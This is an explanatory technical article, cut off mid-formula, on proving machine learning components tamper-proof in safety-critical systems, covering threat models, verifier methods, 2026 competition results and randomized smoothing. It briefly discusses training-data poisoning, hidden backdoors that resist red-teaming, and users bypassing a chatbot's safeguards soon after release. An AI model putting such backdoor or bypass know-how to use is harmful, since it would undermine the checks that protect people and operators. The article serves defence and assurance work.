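# Verifiably tamper-proof machine learning in safety-critical systems: what verification can and cannot guarantee today

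## What tamper-proof would mean, and why safety-critical systems ask for it

Machine learning builds software whose behaviour comes from example data rather than from rules a programmer writes. A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or wreck the plant it controls. Engineers who use machine learning in such systems have to worry about tampering as well as ordinary mistakes. Tampering means deliberately changing the data, software, hardware or surroundings so that the system does harm. A machine learning system would be tamper-proof if no change within an attacker's stated reach could make it violate a stated safety property. It would be verifiably tamper-proof if someone who trusts neither its maker nor its operator could check this.

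"Tamper-proof" is easy to confuse with two weaker terms. A tamper-resistant system makes tampering difficult, as a bank safe does. The claim rests on tests in which someone with specified tools failed to break in within a given number of hours, or on estimates of the resources an attack would take. A tamper-evident system may not prevent tampering but ensures that someone will notice it, like the seal on a medicine bottle. Even a tamper-proof system is only secure against an attacker with stated capabilities, since no system withstands an attacker who can replace the whole machine. The threat model states what the attacker can see, change and compute.

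Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that people outside an organisation are often badly placed to judge whether a developer's conduct matches its principles. They asked for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. A good audit report would meet this broad definition of "verifiable". Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove statements about programs, aims at certainty, but only relative to assumptions that somebody has to write down.

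### Where a tampered output does harm

A collision-avoidance system on an aircraft uses the position and speed of other traffic to advise the pilot or autopilot to turn, climb or carry on. Researchers have compressed the advice tables of ACAS Xu, one such system for drones, into small neural networks. If someone tampered with the networks' output, the system could advise a turn towards the other aircraft, or give an all-clear while the two converge.

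Industrial protection systems act only when a process leaves its safe range. If the temperature in a chemical reactor spikes, the protection system opens a relief valve and starts emergency cooling. An attacker who suppresses this response lets the reactor run past its limit, and one who triggers it at will can keep the plant shut down. Neural networks are gradually moving into this kind of work. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues describe projects at the European particle physics laboratory that use them to regulate cooling towers and to align crystal collimators in the Large Hadron Collider. The process industry's functional safety standard, however, does not yet consider neural networks in protection systems.

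In medicine, a tampered dose from an insulin pump with a learned controller can push a patient's blood sugar dangerously low. Patients differ so much that an unusual dose may not reveal the tampering. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that each new patient may fall outside the data a clinical model was trained on.

Detecting tampering is more useful in some of these settings than in others. A chemical plant usually has a safe state to fall back on, so a tamper-evident controller may be good enough if it raises the alarm in time. Two aircraft seconds from collision have no such state, and an alarm that the collision-avoidance advice has been tampered with would come too late to replace it.

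### A network small enough to tamper with by hand

A neural network is a long formula made up of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The results become the inputs to the next layer. In networks that people try to verify, the most common such function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the examples.

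Here is a made-up network with three neurons. It reads one temperature x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sets the opening y of a heating valve, where 0 is shut and 1 is fully open.

h₁ = ReLU(x − 0.500), h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.501), h₃ = ReLU(x − 0.502)

y = 1000·h₁ − 2000·h₂ + 1000·h₃

The terms are zero or cancel at almost every temperature, so the valve stays shut. Between 0.500 and 0.502 they don't cancel, and the output rises to 1 at x = 0.501 before falling back to 0. An engineer who tests 101 temperatures (0.00, 0.01 and so on up to 1.00) gets 0 every time and misses the spike.

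But if the reading moves from 0.500 to 0.501, the valve goes from shut to fully open. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that turns a right output into a wrong one. In image recognition, the change can be too faint for a person to see. Attackers can make such changes, but Fink and colleagues note that sensor noise and disturbances in the environment can produce them too. The weights are as exposed as the input. Computers store the sign of a number in a single bit, and if someone flips that bit for the weight −2000, the output at x = 1 jumps from 0 to 1,996.

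A specification is the property to prove, stated precisely enough for a machine to check. For the valve, it might be "y < 0.5 for every x between 0 and 1". Fink and colleagues describe a process in which a safety engineer states the requirement in words, a control engineer turns it into limits on the controlled process, and a specialist in formal methods encodes those limits as a formula. The three usually need several rounds.

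A proof covers every possible input, including the infinitely many temperatures between 0 and 1, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. The valve network's output is linear between its kinks, so its largest value must lie at a kink or at an end of the range. It is therefore enough to evaluate the network at 0, 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 1. These evaluations show that the specification is false, with 0.501 as the counterexample. If the specification had been "y never exceeds 1", the same five evaluations would have proved it.

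A program that does this job is called a verifier. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always proves or disproves the property given enough time. Checking all the kinks is both sound and complete. A quicker method bounds each neuron separately. It finds that h₁ is at most 0.5, h₃ is at most 0.498 and h₂ is at least 0, so y can't exceed 998. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the true property "y never exceeds 1", so the method has to return "unknown", which makes it sound but incomplete. Unsoundness is the more serious fault because a false proof can get somebody killed, while incompleteness wastes effort.

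### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee about any part of the system can take the same form: for every change in set A, property P holds, provided assumptions T hold. For the valve network, one true guarantee is that for every shift of up to 0.0004 in a reading of 0.500 (A), the output stays below 0.5 (P), provided that the chip does the arithmetic exactly and the weights in its memory are the ones in the proof (T). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar scheme for AI in general. It uses a safety specification in place of P and a mathematical model of the world to describe most of what A and T cover, and it adds a verifier that produces a certificate for others to audit.

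A guarantee of this form can be true and still protect nobody if A is too small or P is the wrong property. *Science of Safe AI* criticizes work on computer vision for mostly limiting the attacker to tiny numerical changes in each picture, when the changes that matter in practice come from rain, fog or somebody altering the scene. The right P is often hard to find for learned components, because people tend to use machine learning exactly where nobody could write down the rules. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) lists the missing specification among the main reasons a trained model is unlikely to reach the very high reliability that is conceivable for ordinary software.

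T may be false, and this is the hardest of these failures to notice because nothing in the proof shows it. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and the real product may not match that description. It adds that proofs can contain errors, whether a person or a program wrote them. The trusted base is the part of T made up of the hardware, software, keys and people that must be honest and correct. Reading T first helps a buyer judge what a guarantee is worth.

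### From the training data to the actuator

An attacker may tamper with a system at any stage, from its training data to the moving parts it controls, and the evidence needed to rule out an attack differs from stage to stage.

An attacker can poison the training data by adding, deleting or relabelling examples to shift what the model learns. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The relevant evidence is a mathematical bound showing that altering up to a given number of examples cannot change a particular prediction. During the training run, the attacker is likely to be an insider or a contractor, who can change the code, use data other than what was agreed, or skip steps. An outsider would want a cryptographic proof that the stated procedure, applied to a stated dataset, produced the model's weights. To pin down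 the dataset without revealing it, the developer publishes a short value called a commitment.

Training produces a weights file, which somebody can swap or edit like any other file. A digital signature exposes the change, provided the signing key is safe. Once the file is loaded onto a chip, an attacker who has physical access or has compromised neighbouring software may flip bits in memory after every check on the file has passed. Chips can supply attestation, a signed statement of which software and data they have loaded. That statement covers only the moment of loading, so later bit flips need other defences.

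An attacker can tamper with what a sensor reads without access to the computer, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign, sending a false radio signal or pointing a lamp at a camera. Proofs over a region of inputs, like the one for the valve, apply to this kind of attack.

Discussions of machine learning tend to leave out the last links between a model's output and its physical effect. As Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) point out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, software never carries out a safety function on its own. It computes values and sends them over a channel to an actuator, such as a motor or valve, that acts on the world. An attacker on that channel can replace a correct output with a harmful one. Message authentication, a cryptographic check on each command, can detect the replacement. If the attacker has compromised the actuator itself, evidence about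 the neural network doesn't help, but an independent device can help by measuring the physical result and intervening.

Much of the evidence along this chain concerns integrity, meaning that the right model, from the right data, ran on an unmodified chip. The rest concerns safety, meaning whether the model behaves well. A signature on the valve network's file would be valid, and attestation would confirm that the chip had loaded the file, but the valve would still fly open at 0.501. Even a flawless safety proof about one file is worthless if the chip is running another. A claim to be tamper-proof needs both kinds of evidence, but one kind is often presented as the other.

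### Why testing cannot supply the guarantee

Long before neural networks, engineers of aircraft and reactors had to show that their systems rarely failed, and the obvious method is to run the system and count the failures. The best-known target, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, allows civil transport aeroplanes fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Even at that rate, one critical system among the many on board would have about a one-in-ten chance of causing at least one such failure across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years of service. The target formally excluded software faults, and Littlewood and Strigini thought this exemption unreasonable.

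How long must a system run without failing before anyone may claim that figure? Suppose failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in t hours is then

P(no failure) = e^(−λt)

To claim at 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system as bad as λ would have had less than a 5% chance of producing it. That gives

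t = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

With λ = 10⁻⁹ the answer is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Ladkin and Littlewood give the same rule as a table and show how many more hours higher confidence requires. At 99% confidence, the factor of 3 becomes 4.6, which gives about 525,000 years.

Running several copies at once shortens the test. The formula in a set of NASA slides (2023) divides by the number of devices times the hours each one runs, so 10,000 copies working day and night would need 34 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli worked through a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They expected a single copy to run for 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies for 114 years. Any repair also weakens the evidence gathered so far. Littlewood and Strigini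 argue that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, and that only another long run without failures can show the fix was good. This argument applies more strongly to retraining a network, which changes all its weights together.

Some reliability targets can feasibly be tested. A protection system that acts only on demand may have a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, which by the rule of three requires a feasible 30,000 demands without a failure. Simulation also helps. An aircraft system that handles ten inputs a second goes through about 10¹⁴ of them in 3 billion hours, and a computer running a million inputs a second could process that many in three and a half years. Butler and Finelli considered faster-than-real-time testing and objected that somebody must also decide whether each output was right, which often takes longer than producing it. That objection is now somewhat weaker for a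 small network with a formal specification.

The question of which inputs to run still matters. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the statistics hold only if future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as the tested ones, and a similar distribution is not enough. They illustrate this with software that has a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. The operating logs never contain that combination, so they show no failures. Then a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, and the software stops doing its job. In a footnote they add that a malicious insider who knew the combination could keep the function out of action almost continually. A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden mode of this kind that someone has installed deliberately.

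They also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning in any way. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

Redundancy is the other traditional solution. If three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs and the majority vote decides the output, the voted system would fail about three times in a trillion runs, provided the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli show how much this result depends on independence. They describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. That experiment involved no adversary, and an attacker who can search for one input that fools all three versions has good reason to do so.

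Bensalem and colleagues write the failure probability of a classifier in a way that makes the general trouble plain:

G = Σₓ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x)

N(x) is the network's answer, f(x) is the right answer, and the bracket equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. O(x) is the operational profile, the probability that input x occurs in use. G is an average, and all the test hours in the arithmetic above go into estimating it. An attacker ignores O(x) and looks for any x within reach where the bracket equals 1. If one exists, they can make the failure rate under attack as high as they like, however small G is. The valve network breaks its specification on one temperature in a thousand if readings are spread evenly. Larger weights could narrow the spike to one in a billion, but an attacker could still submit 0.501.

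The same holds for scores on benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that average benchmark accuracy measures a system's capability and does not quantify its reliability. Red-teaming, in which hired testers act as attackers, tests the threat more directly and finds real faults, but failing to find a fault does not prove that none exists. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. In the worst case, they add, someone has planted a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger, and no amount of red-teaming is likely to find it.

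So the guarantee has to cover every input in A, including those nobody tried, and this requires reasoning about the inside of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion without considering an attacker. They argue that where very high confidence is required, testing alone is insufficient, and somebody has to understand the design of the critical parts thoroughly. That is difficult for a trained network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification can provide a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions, but that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most capable AI systems. Five evaluations were enough to reveal the valve network's hidden behaviour because it has three neurons and one input.

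## Proving a network's output for every input in a region

A verifier tests a specification by searching for an input that breaks it. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, divide the specification into two conditions. The precondition states which inputs the requirement covers, and the postcondition states which outputs are acceptable. The verifier then has to answer a single question, the query:

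Is there an input x that satisfies the precondition and whose output N(x) violates the postcondition?

If no such input exists, the verifier reports that the query is unsatisfiable, and this result is the proof. If one exists, the verifier returns it as a counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but relying on an "unsatisfiable" result requires trusting the verifier.

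For the valve network, the precondition was 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, the postcondition was y < 0.5, and x = 0.501 was a counterexample. For an image classifier, the usual requirement is robustness, which means no small change to the picture may alter the predicted class. The precondition is a box around one picture in which each pixel's value may change by up to ε, the perturbation radius. A counterexample is any picture in the box for which some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one.

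The proof guarantees that the output satisfies the postcondition (P) for every input in the region (A), provided that the verifier is sound, the chip's arithmetic matches the arithmetic in the proof, and the weights in use are the ones the verifier read (T). The guarantee protects against an attacker who tampers with the input if the region contains every input the attacker can produce.

### Bounding the output

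Take a network with two neurons,

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where x can be anything from −1 to 1, and suppose the requirement is that y is at most 1.5. The network computes the size of x without its sign, so y never exceeds 1 and the requirement is true. A verifier needs a way to prove this that also works on networks too large for a person to read.

Interval bounds, the quick method from the valve example, needs the least computation. It bounds each neuron separately, layer by layer. Here ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds y between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the proof fails. The bound is loose because y could only reach 2 if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

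A loose bound is still sound, and verification of ordinary software has long relied on the same principle. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that when an analyser can't model a program's behaviour exactly, it considers a larger set of behaviours that includes all the real ones. Anything it proves about the larger set is true of the program, but the analyser may raise false alarms about behaviours that never occur. Careful engineering can make false alarms rare, as in Astrée, an analyser of this kind that the review describes, which raises very few when checking aircraft software of a few million lines for run-time errors.

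Linear relaxation gives a tighter bound because it keeps x in the formula. Suppose the interval bounds show that a neuron's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Over that range the graph of ReLU is a line with one bend, and the straight line joining its two ends never falls below it:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2. Putting in z = x for the first neuron and z = −x for the second gives

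y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel, and the verifier has proved the requirement without trying a single input.

The verifier also needs lower bounds, because a later layer may multiply a neuron's output by a negative weight. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU. Verifiers in the CROWN family work backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with its upper line where a larger value would raise the output and with its lower line where a larger value would reduce it. The result is a linear formula in the network's inputs. Its largest value over a box is easy to find by setting each input to whichever end of its range raises the total. A later version, α-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the bound, according to the developers' account reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP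 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

On the valve network, bounding each neuron separately gave a ceiling of 998 for an output that never exceeds 1. The upper lines for h₁ and h₃ are 0.5x and 0.498x, and the best slope for the lower line of h₂ is 0.499. Together they give

y ≤ 500x + 498x − 998(x − 0.501) ≈ 500

That halves the ceiling but leaves it 500 times too high. The straight lines fit badly because each must span the whole range from 0 to 1, while all of the network's interesting behavior occurs between 0.500 and 0.502.

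### Splitting the problem

Branch and bound tightens the bounds by cutting the region into pieces. In the two-neuron network, the natural place to cut is x = 0. On the left piece, x is never positive, so ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1. On the right piece, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1. Once the region is split, interval bounds are enough to prove that y is at most 1.

In general, the verifier keeps a list of unsettled pieces of the region. It takes one, bounds the output on it, and removes it from the list if the bound meets the requirement. Otherwise it tests some inputs from the piece for a counterexample, then cuts the piece in two and puts both halves on the list. When the list is empty, the proof is complete. On the valve network, cuts at the three kinks leave four pieces on which the network is linear, so the verifier can now prove that y never exceeds 1.

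Cutting up the input range works for networks with a handful of inputs, but an image has thousands. Verifiers for larger networks therefore split on neurons. One branch assumes a neuron's input is positive, so its ReLU passes the value on unchanged, and the other assumes it is negative, so the ReLU outputs 0. A neuron needs no split if its bounds already show that its input never changes sign. Once every ReLU is on a known side, the network is a linear formula, and standard optimisation software can find its exact maximum. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given unlimited time. However, the number of branches can double with every neuron split, so verifiers need good bounds to close most branches early.

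The current leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. Its β component adds the assumptions made in each branch to the linear bounds, which would otherwise omit them. Bounding a branch consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle many branches at once.

### Searching with a solver

Another approach gives the query to a general-purpose solver. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, presented a solver that extends simplex, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex can't handle the bend in a ReLU. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, b for the value that enters the ReLU and f for the value that leaves it, and at first doesn't require f to equal the ReLU of b.

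For the two-neuron network, the linear part is b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂, with x between −1 and 1. To look for a counterexample, the solver adds the condition y > 1.5. One solution of the linear part is x = 0, f₁ = 1.6, f₂ = 0 and y = 1.6. It isn't a real counterexample, because f₁ should be ReLU(0), which is 0. If the solver tries to repair this by lowering f₁ to 0, f₂ has to rise above 1.5 to keep y above 1.5, but f₂ should also be 0. If it raises b₁ to 1.6 instead, x leaves its range.

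After enough failed repairs, the solver splits on the first neuron. If x is at least 0, then f₁ = x and f₂ = 0, so y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then f₁ = 0 and f₂ = −x, and again y is at most 1. Both cases contradict y > 1.5, so the query is unsatisfiable. This approach can take less work than splitting every neuron from the start, because many neurons never cause a mismatch that the solver can't repair. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) credits the method's practical efficiency to the many cases in which it needs no split.

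Katz and colleagues followed Reluplex with Marabou, a broader verification framework, in 2019. NeuralSAT, a newer verifier, adds clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of assumptions about neurons leads to a contradiction, the program records the combination and never explores it again. Verifiers from the two traditions now share techniques. NeuralSAT computes bounds much as the CROWN family does, and α,β-CROWN passes some smaller networks to an optimisation solver.

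### The ACAS Xu networks

The oldest benchmark for these methods is the set of 45 networks that compress the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables. Each network handles one of five previous advisories and one of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights. The five inputs describe the other aircraft's distance and direction and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

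The benchmark has ten properties from the engineers who designed the system. Property 3, for example, requires that when the intruder is straight ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". To check this, a verifier takes a range for each of the five inputs and must determine whether "clear of conflict" has the lowest score anywhere in the resulting box. Verifiers check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, which makes 186 instances.

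When Katz and colleagues first tried these proofs, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per instance so that all 186 would fit into six hours. Three verifiers (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 instances on the list.

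Much of this progress comes from splitting, also called branch and bound. SuperSimple, a basic verifier that its author entered as a baseline, does no splitting. It runs a quick search for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds once. It completed 54 of the 139 proofs and found 38 of the 47 counterexamples.

The verifiers settled 47 instances, about a quarter of the total, by finding an encounter in which the network breaks the property. The 2026 competition also included 50 new monotonicity queries on ACAS Xu networks. These queries compare two inputs to check whether an increase in one quantity ever moves the output the wrong way. Four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50.

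### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. An instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Anyone may propose a benchmark, and it enters the regular track if at least half of the competing teams vote for it. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The networks included malware detectors, power-grid models, image classifiers and a predictor of wear in aircraft parts. The organisers ran all the tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost.

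A correct proof or a valid counterexample scores 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. One mistake cancels fifteen correct answers, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives every benchmark the same weight.

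For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one reporting a counterexample has to supply it, and the organisers run the network on it. A claimed proof therefore stands unless somebody finds a valid counterexample, so a tool can get credit for an answer it hasn't proved. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and searches around the most extreme outputs. Its developer describes its "unsatisfiable" answers as high-confidence but unsound, yet the competition credited it with 204 of them.

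These are the regular-track results of the four highest-placed tools and the baseline:

| Tool | Main method | Score (of 2,400) | Instances settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear relaxation, branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | Mixture of bounding methods, branch and bound | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | Geometric bounds, branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
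| NeuralSAT | Clause learning with bounds | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | Linear relaxation, no splitting | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

The winner settled 94% of the instances, but that figure overstates what verifiers can do. Nearly a third of all instances (1,080) came from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights each, and the top two tools solved every one. Without that benchmark, the winner's share falls to 91%. Neither figure predicts how likely a verifier is to succeed on a new network, because the benchmark proposers choose the instances. For the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, they removed the pictures that a basic version of CROWN could verify and kept only a small share with known counterexamples.

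SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. A simple search catches most of the faults that any method can find. Sophisticated methods are much more useful for proving that a network has no fault, and a safety case needs those proofs.

α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported results for seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The newcomer in second place is more surprising. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University produced Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly running the model Opus 4.8. Their description calls the tool "vibe-coded", meaning that a person directs an AI system and the AI writes the code. It finished nine places above nnenum, an older verifier from the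 same university, and had no wrong answers in the regular track.

Anyone who relies on a verifier's proofs must trust that the verifier is sound. Vibecheck's clean record over some 3,000 answers is good evidence of soundness, but it comes from testing. A user who wants stronger assurance would need proofs that a separate, simpler program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal for the competition.

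### When the network steers a physical system

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single advisory, but whether two aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft respond. Closed-loop verification addresses this by analysing the network together with a mathematical model of the machine it controls, called the plant.

The method computes a reachable set, which is guaranteed to contain every state the plant could be in at a given moment. The verifier starts with a set of possible initial states. It bounds the network's output over that set, as it would for a single query, and then uses the equations of motion to bound where the plant could be when the network next acts. The next step starts from this new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the verifier has proved the system safe for the period it covered.

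Every step makes the set somewhat larger than necessary, and later steps start from that enlarged set. One benchmark, in which a cart balances a pole, has 500 steps because the network acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. If each step widened the set by 1% more than necessary, the final set would be about 145 times as wide as necessary.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 closed-loop benchmarks. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed when the car in front suddenly brakes. The safe distance is 10 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that the car keeps this distance for the next five seconds, each in at most 3.2 seconds of computing time.

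The aircraft benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and each has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is descending towards it. Every second a network issues an advisory, and the pilot responds with an acceleration from a permitted range. The requirement is that the vertical gap stays above 100 feet for ten seconds. Some tools couldn't handle every possible choice by the pilot, so the organisers allowed two simplifications: the pilot always uses the middle of the permitted range, or always the value that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach, the two tools that tried both, agreed on every case:

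| Initial descent | Pilot uses middle acceleration | Pilot uses worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proved | Counterexample |
| 25.5 feet per second | Counterexample | Counterexample |
| 28.5 feet per second | Counterexample | Counterexample |

The second row can be checked by hand. Suppose the intruder starts 129 feet below, the smallest gap the benchmark allows, and the network keeps advising the pilot not to descend. The permitted upward acceleration then ranges from 8.05 to 10.7 feet per second squared. With the middle value, 9.4, the gap shrinks to about 102.8 feet after two seconds and then grows again. With 8.05, the gap is 97.7 feet after three seconds, which violates the requirement. Whether the same networks are "verified" therefore depends on an assumption about how firmly the pilot pulls up, which is not part of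 the networks.

Another difference in assumptions affected the results on a single-pendulum benchmark. Three tools modeled the network as updating its command every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies, and proved the requirement. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that updates its command continuously, and it found a violation. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems.

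Some benchmarks show how close the tools are to their limits. For a small four-rotor aircraft that has to reach and hold a certain altitude, CORA finished in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach had to cut the starting region into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach managed the proof only for a starting region a hundred times narrower in each of six directions. No tool solved a spacecraft docking problem in full, though JuliaReach succeeded after halving the range of starting speeds. The spacecraft behaved well in simulations, but CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement itself, a speed limit that is nonlinear because it varies with the distance to the other craft.

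The way a network is trained can make it much easier to verify. A robot navigation benchmark includes two controllers of the same size, one trained with an ordinary method and the other with a method that uses whole sets of states at a time. The verifier CORA took 412 seconds on the ordinarily trained controller and 2.3 seconds on the other.

No controller in the competition has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The tools solved essentially the same instances as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. Closed-loop proofs therefore lag well behind proofs about single outputs, even though they are closer to what a safety engineer wants to know. They also require T to include the assumption that the model of the plant matches the real machine.

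### Inputs, specifications and weights outside the proof

A proof covers only the inputs in its region, and the region can be very small. In one competition benchmark, on indoor object recognition with a moving camera, the proofs cover shifts along one axis of around a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. Each robustness proof also covers only inputs close to a single picture. Ideally a specification would cover every input the network will receive in use, but as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, there is usually no precise mathematical definition of that set. Specifications commonly use small regions around the training examples instead, which leaves the space between them uncovered, and an attacker can choose an input from that space.

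Even a proof over a region that covers every possible reading may not protect against false readings. Property 3 of ACAS Xu constrains the network when the inputs place the intruder straight ahead. If an attacker sends false signals that place the intruder safely behind, the network can advise "clear of conflict" and still satisfy the property. The proof covers the reported position, which matches the real one only if the sensors are right. A robustness property offers better protection because it fixes the right answer for the true reading and requires the same answer for every false reading within ε. It gives no guarantee against an attacker who can shift the reading by more than ε.

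A mistake in the specification can also make the proof worthless. Suppose an engineer mistypes the valve's precondition as x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0. No number satisfies both, so no counterexample exists and the verifier reports a proof of any requirement, even "the valve never opens". The standard file format, VNN-LIB, has made such mistakes easy. The user has to negate the requirement by hand, since the file describes the counterexample. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics fills a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The first version of the format also didn't formally define what a file meant, so two verifiers could interpret the same file differently. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict type rules, which help catch malformed files but can't ensure that the specification states the right requirement.

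Finally, the proof applies to one set of weights. If somebody multiplies the first term of the two-neuron network by 1.6, y reaches 1.6 at x = 1 and the requirement fails. Retraining, compressing or tampering with a network invalidates the proof in the same way. The region A can include some weight changes. For instance, the two-neuron network satisfies its requirement for any multipliers between 0 and 1.5 on its two terms. Recent versions of the verifier NNV can analyse small changes of this kind, but flipping a single bit can change a weight by far more.

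The other option is to repeat the proof after each change. This is practical for ACAS Xu, since all 186 instances take at most six hours on one rented machine. The new proof does not cover later changes in the computer's memory.

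## Certificates from voting over noisy inputs or split training data

Verifiers that track every neuron need more computation as the network grows. Voting methods don't require access to the network's internals. They replace a single prediction with a vote among many, designed so that an attacker who can make only limited changes to the input or training data can change only a limited share of the votes. If 70 of 100 votes go to one class and the attacker can change at most 10, that class still wins by at least 60 to 40, regardless of how the votes were produced.

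Randomized smoothing protects against small changes to an input by running one network on many noisy copies of it and taking a vote among the outputs. Partition aggregation trains many networks, each on a separate part of the data, and has them vote to protect against poisoning.

### Voting over noisy copies of an input

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, called the base classifier, and build a new classifier g from it:

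g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The classifier g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input and returns the class that f is most likely to give the noisy input.

In the valve network, the valve counts as open when y is at least 0.5, which happens only for readings between 0.5005 and 0.5015. At x = 0.501 the base classifier outputs "open". With noise of σ = 0.1, a noisy copy of 0.501 lands in that range only about 0.4% of the time, so "shut" wins with about 99.6% of the votes. The spike is still in the network, but it no longer affects the smoothed classifier's output. Smoothing would also remove a narrow response that the engineer wanted. It builds a different system, which has to add the noise and count the votes every time it runs, so it proves nothing about the original network.

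Suppose the winning class gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half. Then g returns the same class for every input closer to x than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

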